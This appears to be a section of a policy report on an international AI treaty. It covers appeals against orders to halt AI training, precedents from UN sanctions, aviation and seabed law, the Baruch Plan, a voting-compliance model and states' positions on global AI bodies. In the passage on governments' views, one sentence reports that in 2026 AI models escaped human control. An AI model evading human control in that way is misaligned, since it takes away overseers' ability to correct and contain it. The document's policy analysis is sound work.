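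The UN reports that 70 of the first 100 removal requests that completed the process succeeded. Some of those applicants may have been listed correctly and cut their ties with al-Qaeda later. The process was still in use in June 2025, when the committee removed another name. Committee members have apparently never overridden a recommendation to remove someone.

The Court of Justice nevertheless held in 2013 that this procedure fell short of effective judicial protection. Kadi had argued that the Ombudsperson couldn't compel governments to provide evidence, and that an applicant might never learn which government had proposed the listing. The Ombudsperson also handles only one list, which now covers Islamic State as well as al-Qaeda. People on the UN's other sanctions lists must use a weaker procedure.

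An AI treaty could declare the committee's orders final, but a European company could still challenge the EU or national measure that implemented an order to halt.

### Governments as judges

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a political body of 36 governments, acts as a court for disputes about the organisation's founding treaty that states can't settle by negotiation. A government can't vote in its own dispute, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or an arbitral tribunal.

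In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four governments objected that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which they said the council had no power to judge. A year later the council rejected the objection by secret ballot, without discussing it or giving reasons. One ground of appeal in the ICJ's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article II* (2020) was a "manifest lack of due process".

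The court unanimously rejected the appeals in July 2020 and held by fifteen votes to one that the council could hear Qatar's claims, according to the American Society of International Law. The judges treated the council's jurisdiction as an objective question of law and found that, because the council had answered it correctly, its procedure had done no fundamental harm. They encouraged the council to give reasons in future. Qatar's neighbours reopened their airspace in January 2021, before the council had ruled on the complaint itself.

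That reasoning would be little help to an AI company whose work had been halted, because its main complaint would be about the facts. Judges can correct a legal error by reading the treaty, but they would have to examine a test to tell whether it exaggerated a model's abilities.

The council first ruled on the substance of a dispute in 2025. Australia and the Netherlands had complained about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The council found Russia responsible in May (AP, 2025) and issued its written decision on 30 June. Russia had pulled out of the proceedings in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*, but it appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025.

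Russia argues that the aviation treaty doesn't apply during armed conflict. It also disputes the council's standard of proof and handling of evidence (ASIL summarises the grounds). Its complaints include the council's reliance on an investigation led by the Netherlands, a party to the case. Courts also accept evidence from one side, but they expect the other side to test it, and Russia gave up that chance when it withdrew. The appeal appears to have still been undecided in December 2026.

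Russia also says the decision has not come into force because it is under appeal, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*. The treaty supports this, since an appeal suspends most of the council's decisions. A ruling on whether an airline complies with the treaty normally stays in force, presumably because the drafters didn't want an airline that broke the rules to keep flying during an appeal.

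### Global administrative law

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, proposed holding international bodies to standards like those national law sets for government agencies. They saw an "accountability deficit" because these bodies increasingly made decisions that affected people and firms without being fully controlled by national governments and courts. They used the term "global administrative law" for the rules and practices that make such bodies accountable, especially through openness, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review.

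Kingsbury and his co-authors found parts of this law already in use. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges had faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal hearing. The world anti-doping code required a written, reasoned decision against an athlete. The World Bank had an Inspection Panel that heard complaints from people affected by its projects, but it could only report and recommend, not stop a project. They called the UN's early procedure for removing names from sanctions lists "highly problematic", because listed people had no procedural rights and depended on a government to take up their case. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson four years later.

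Critics doubt that better procedures can justify so much power. *Inter-Public Legality or Post-Public Legitimacy?* describes global administrative law as shifting the basis of legitimacy from the will of states to "publicness", which leaves open whose public counts. The British lawyer Carol Harlow argued in 2006 that a universal set of administrative principles was hard to identify and not especially desirable. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni warned that fair procedures do little for poor countries if the rules themselves favour powerful countries.

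Chimni's objection is strong against a council of only the United States and China, since a hearing for a halted company would do nothing for the countries without a vote. But the company in the running case wants someone independent to check whether the staff applied the rules correctly, rather than a say in the rules themselves, and global administrative law is well suited to that kind of review.

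### Secret evidence and late hearings

Much of the evidence against the model would come from the company's own computers. The company could repeat the test and hire experts to dispute the results, whereas Kadi could respond only to a summary. Other evidence would be harder to share, such as a whistleblower's name or a rival government's intelligence that someone had already used the model in an attack.

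Scher and colleagues expect their agency to depend heavily on national intelligence services. They suggest it might adapt a common rule among those services that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. They note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. A judge reviewing a halt might then see as little of the evidence as the judges in the Kadi case did. A treaty could let the agency act on undisclosed intelligence for a few days before it had to show the material to a judge or stop relying on it. A security-cleared lawyer could argue the company's side, as happens in some British cases.

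A hearing would usually have to come after the order. In the Kadi case, the Court of Justice required the EU to hear a person before renewing an asset freeze, but not before imposing the first one, since a warning would let the person move the money. Similarly, a company warned of a halt could copy its model to another site.

The evidence also has to be recent enough. The judges accepted that events in 1992 might have justified freezing Kadi's assets in 2002, but not keeping them frozen in 2008. By the same reasoning, extending a pause should require a new test.

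### Does the order stand during an appeal?

If an appeal suspended the halt, a company six weeks from finishing its model could file one and finish before it was decided. Existing bodies have different rules on whether an appeal suspends a ruling.

| Measure | Who can challenge it | Who decides | Does it stay in force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN listing for links to al-Qaeda | The listed person, through the Ombudsperson | The committee, which normally follows advice to remove a name | Yes |
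| EU asset freeze | The listed person | EU courts | Yes, unless a judge suspends it |
| Aviation council decision | States in the dispute | ICJ or an arbitral tribunal | Usually not, except for rulings on an airline's compliance |
| Euratom sanction, as at Lingen | The company | Court of Justice | No, unless the court orders enforcement |
| Seabed Authority penalty | The mining company | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Penalties wait; emergency orders take effect |

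The Seabed Authority's rule is probably the best model. The Authority can't enforce a fine, suspension or termination of a contract until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. Emergency orders are exempt. An AI treaty could similarly keep a halt in force during an appeal while delaying fines and the removal of chips until the judges rule.

The company could also ask a judge to suspend the halt early. Kingsbury and colleagues record that in 2002 the president of the EU's lower court refused to suspend the freeze on another group of listed people because he saw no urgency. An AI developer could show urgency more easily, since a competitor might gain ground every day, but the people whose networks the model could attack would have an urgent interest in keeping the halt.

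The ICJ took about two years to decide the Qatar appeals, and the aviation council took more than three to rule on MH17. An AI treaty would need judges on call, with technical advisers who worked for neither the agency nor a developer. The judges might check within three days whether the staff had specific evidence and had read it reasonably, then decide the facts for themselves within a month. The Seabed Disputes Chamber is a useful precedent because companies can bring cases there, but its treaty bars it from substituting its discretion for the Seabed Authority's. An AI court should probably have the same limit on questions of policy, such as how much risk is acceptable, but not on whether a test result is correct.

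### Who pays for a mistake?

When an EU court annuls a measure, the measure is treated in law as if it had never existed. According to the 2013 judgment, this can help restore a person's reputation. A developer, however, would still have lost weeks to a competitor.

Courts have been cautious about awarding compensation. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly placed under sanctions, asked for millions of euros and received €50,000. The law of the sea allows more in principle, since it makes the Seabed Authority liable for the actual damage caused by its wrongful acts. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing human extinction from AI, suggested giving the AI regulator a kill switch and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly.

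A pause can prove unnecessary even if the staff were right to order it. Suppose they order one whenever they see a one-in-ten chance of serious damage. Even if they estimate the risk perfectly, about nine of every ten pauses will prove unnecessary. If each pause stops 10,000 chips for a week and costs $3.4 million in rent and $300 million in lost business, as assumed earlier, those nine would cost the companies about $31 million in rent and $2.7 billion in business. A fund could afford to refund the rent automatically. Compensating companies for all the lost business would make the staff afraid to act, so the treaty could reserve that for cases where they ignored evidence or acted in bad faith.

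International organisations are normally immune from lawsuits in national courts, but the agency might not be if its treaty offered no remedy. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a lawsuit in Germany, but it considered whether the two men suing had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. If a halted company had no alternative, national judges would have a reason to hear its case.

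### What the AI drafts provide

Neither of MIRI's drafts gives a company a right to challenge a pause. The pause clause doesn't require the agency to give reasons, hold a hearing or set an end date. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, governments can appeal against "excessive delays" in approving a mid-sized run, but only to the Director-General or the council. The November draft omits this appeal.

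Both drafts have a procedure for disputes between governments. A government accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council decides. It can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the chemical weapons treaty. They mention that the treaty encourages governments to take disputes to the ICJ, but their own draft leaves that step out.

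In the September draft, eight of the fifteen council members could find against any government. In the November version, the council could not find that the United States or China had broken the agreement without that country's consent. The same limit applies when the council reviews whether a military strike was necessary and proportionate. MIRI's summary of May 2026 lists the dispute procedure among the alternatives meant to avert military conflict. The procedure is a weak alternative for a country in dispute with the United States or China, since either can block a finding against itself.

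The Director-General, who would probably sign the pause orders, has little protection either. Under both drafts the council can recall the Director-General, and neither lists the grounds for doing so. The chemical weapons organisation dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, in 2002 after he clashed with the United States over inspections. A tribunal for the staff of international organisations upheld parts of his complaint the following year, but he didn't get his job back.

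The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a separate proposal, suggests that an AI regime could include "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", alongside a council, a scientific commission and an agency. The mechanism is a sensible addition, but it would help the company in the running case only if companies as well as governments could use it.

An independent court might also make it easier to remove the American and Chinese vetoes over pauses. Each government presumably wants its veto partly to protect its companies from false alarms and from orders meant to help a rival. Judges who could lift an unjustified pause within days would give each government much of that protection without letting it cancel a justified pause.

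## Would powerful states join, comply and stay?

Independent judges might make it easier for the United States and China to give up their vetoes over pauses. But the Soviet Union, whose agreement was needed most, rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have removed the veto over punishing violations of atomic energy controls.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan for controlling atomic energy to the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that this would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control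 would be illegal. Forethought's plan for a single AGI project would simplify inspection in a similar way.

The Authority's rules would carry penalties, for instance for running a dangerous project without a licence. The permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, so Baruch demanded an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did so partly because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which he thought too short for a long debate. The company in the running case would need only weeks.

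The United States promised to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was fully working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States kept the only atomic weapons in the world. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet Union proposed that governments ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards.

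*Time* reported that delegates privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic". The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that it violated the UN Charter. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including the ban, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). President Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

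The veto clause may not have been why the plan failed. Soviet documents collected by the University of Maryland suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The clause also offered less than it seemed to, since punishing a great power would probably have meant war under any voting rule. The order of concessions is the more useful warning for AI. A trailing country will be reluctant to accept a freeze while the leading country keeps what it has already built, and a cap on new training runs would leave the United States with the strongest existing models.

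Scher and colleagues make the opposite choice from Baruch, and their two vetoes should at least make the superpowers more likely to join.

### When would an outvoted state obey?

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) examines which voting rules can last when nobody can force members to comply. Their 2003 working paper sets out the underlying model in detail.

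Three states vote once a year on a joint limit, which works only if all three follow it. A state that favours the limit gains 6 if it takes effect, and a state that opposes it loses 8. Before each vote, every state is equally likely to favour or oppose the limit.

If two votes are enough, a limit passes in two situations. All three states favour it one time in eight, for a total gain of 18. Exactly two favour it three times in eight, for a total of 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. The average gain for each state is therefore

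U = (1/8 × 18 + 3/8 × 4) / 3 = 1.25 a year

Under unanimity, only the first situation counts, so the average falls to 0.75. All three states would therefore prefer majority rule in advance, provided everyone obeyed it.

But a state that has just lost a vote can avoid its loss of 8 by ignoring the limit. In the model, the others then stop cooperating with it for good. Whether it obeys depends on how much it values the future, which the discount factor δ measures. If δ is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. The outvoted state obeys if

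8 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1.25

The left side is what the state saves by defying today's decision, and the right side is the value of cooperation in all later years. The state obeys at δ = 0.9, where the right side is 11.25, but defies the decision at δ = 0.8, where the right side is 5. The two sides are equal at a δ of about 0.865.

Under unanimity, no state is outvoted, so none has to obey a decision it opposed. When governments value the future too little to keep obeying majority decisions, unanimity is the best rule that can last, even though all of them would do better under a majority rule that they obeyed.

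If a council of fifteen raises its voting threshold from eight to ten, an outvoted state still gains just as much by defying the decision. The higher threshold can even make defiance more likely, because fewer useful decisions pass and states therefore have less to gain from future cooperation.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members usually agree. If some issues matter much more than others, the best lasting arrangement may be unanimity for the important ones and majority rule for the rest. This is another reason to require fewer votes for a short pause than for a permanently lower cap.

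Powerful members lose less if an organisation breaks up, so threatening to end cooperation has less effect on them. Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best lasting rule would sometimes give only these members a veto, though they don't prove it. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) studies a similar model and finds that in some cases the best rule resembles the distribution of voting power at the UN. This is a practical argument for vetoes, whether or not they are fair.

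In the model, all members are equally likely to be on the losing side of future votes, an assumption that fits AI badly. The government that hosts the leading developers can expect to lose more often than the others, so it has less to gain from obeying than the example suggests.

### Would a lead in AI weaken the committee?

A government that expects its country's lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to care about future cooperation. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, and each year it sees a 5 per cent chance of gaining a lead large enough that it no longer needs the committee. Next year's cooperation then counts for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, just below the break-even point, so the government defies the decision. If defiance also made the lead more likely, the temptation would be larger than 8.

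The usual reply is that cooperation is more valuable because AI threatens everyone. Suppose each state suffers an expected harm of 1 from dangerous models in every later year without a working committee. The value of cooperation then rises from 1.25 to 2.25 a year.

| Situation | Discount factor | Saved by defying | Value of future cooperation | Does the outvoted state obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
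| Patient governments | 0.9 | 8 | 11.25 | Yes |
| Impatient governments | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | No |
| A 5 per cent yearly chance of a permanent lead | 0.855 | 8 | 7.4 | No |
| The same chance, with shared danger | 0.855 | 8 | 13.3 | Yes |

The disagreement is partly about what kind of danger AI poses. If developers could lose control of their own models, being ahead doesn't protect a country, and the leader needs the committee as much as any other state. But a lead does offer some protection if the main danger is that a rival will use a powerful model first, and the argument that the leader needs the committee is then much weaker.

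A shared danger also helps only if governments believe it exists. At the Security Council in September 2025, the American representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. A year later, AI had become a major topic at the UN General Assembly after models escaped human control and company insiders gave warnings, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Governments may therefore value a committee most just after an incident and lose interest as the memory fades.

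### How often do states leave?

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. The rate has not risen in recent years. By some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave.

States seem to use withdrawal mostly as a bargaining tactic. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after winning lower costs. States are most likely to leave when their preferences differ from other members' or when they are losing power, since a declining state's bargaining position will only get worse. A rising state has more reason to wait. On this evidence, a country losing its lead in AI might be more likely to leave than one gaining it.

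About half of the states that leave international organizations later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Leaving and returning does little harm to a cultural agency, but a government that left an AI committee for two years could train several generations of models before it rejoined.

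Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. That is encouraging for a committee with binding powers, but governments may not have joined the bodies whose powers they feared. The data cover only organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat, so they exclude the treaties most like a deal between two rivals. The United States left two such treaties with Russia, one on missile defences in 2002 and one on medium-range missiles in 2019.

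When an economically or politically powerful state leaves an international organisation, others become more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries left in the next five years. Most organisations survive withdrawals, although losing founding members makes collapse more likely. Survival wouldn't be enough for an AI committee, which could keep meeting for years without the country that has the most dangerous models.

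On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Of these, 31 are UN entities and 35 are not (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The 66 bodies include the UN climate convention and its scientific panel (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026).

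The list is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that it includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to. Some of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states to withdraw. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It would probably want a similar privilege in an AI committee.

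States can also stay in a treaty and disobey rulings made under it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 ruling by an arbitral tribunal on its claims in the South China Sea but is still a party to the Law of the Sea convention. In the running case, the host government might let training continue while its delegate kept attending meetings.

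### What have governments said about a global AI body?

The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2025 that "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the United Nations recorded. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach", Newsday reported, although the panel can only assess evidence.

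On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). He also said that whoever mastered the technology first would win, which is close to the belief in a permanent lead that, in the model, undermines cooperation.

Later that week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S.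 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

American policy has therefore shifted towards direct talks with China, but not towards a body that could overrule the US government. In the running case, one government could use the new channel to warn the other about the model, but neither would have to stop it.

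China speaks much more favourably of global governance. At the 2025 debate its vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for an international consensus on governing AI, and China has since founded its own organisation in Shanghai. China has given up little by taking these positions so far, because none of the bodies it supports can stop a Chinese developer. It also has less to lose from limits on the leading AI power. Brookings cites the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. China's support for global governance could weaken if it took the lead.

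Many smaller countries want international rules because they have no other way to influence the leading developers. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework at the same debate, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted one that would limit the harm from the "immense power" of a few countries and companies.

States disagree about how much control governments should have, even over an advisory panel. Oweke (2026), who represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to give the panel administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The dispute would be sharper over a secretariat that could order a company to stop training.

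Middle powers also avoid choosing between the superpowers. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation, signed the September call for control of frontier AI and joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Such a government might welcome an AI committee that included both superpowers, since it would no longer have to balance one against the other. It would be much less likely to join a committee that one of them opposed.

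### What could persuade them to join?

For most countries, the most attractive reason to join is a share of the benefits. Baruch offered licensed research and peaceful atomic power, and the equity plan reserves a tenth of the project for countries in good standing. In consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group that put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A committee that offered only prohibitions would have trouble attracting members.

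Sharing a dangerous technology can also spread the danger. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI committee could reduce this risk by letting members use models on monitored computers without giving them the model weights. But whoever ran the computers could then cut off a member, so poorer countries would be almost as dependent as before.

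Access to chips is another possible inducement. The Pax Silica initiative had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States plans to fund a system for checking the origin of shipments and speeding them through customs, starting in Panama. A similar system could give the committee's members faster deliveries and help the committee track where chips went. But the initiative currently rests on a nonbinding declaration, and its partners promote rapid growth in AI. They would have to agree to make compliance with safety rules a condition of supply.

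Trager and colleagues propose putting more pressure on countries outside the system by restricting trade with them. But other states would find it hard to punish the United States this way, because it supplies many of their chips and models.

Members could instead compensate a state that loses a vote. In the example with a discount factor of 0.8, the outvoted state saves 8 by defying the decision and loses only 5 in future cooperation. If the two winners each paid it 1.5 to obey, defying would save it only 5, and it would be just willing to obey. At a discount factor of 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 1.25, so each winner would have to pay almost 3.4 and would do better by refusing.

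A second difficulty, which Maggi and Morelli note, is that a state that favours a decision may vote against it to collect the payment. The other members also might not be able to afford a payment large enough to make up for losing a lead in AI.

For the United States and China, the most valuable inducement would probably be proof that the other had stopped too. Baruch told the commission in 1946 that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The two governments could start by each pausing one comparable training run for a week and letting the other's inspectors check the chips. Each would lose about the same time, and either could end the arrangement if the other cheated. If it worked, they would have some evidence that neither would fall behind the other by obeying a larger committee.
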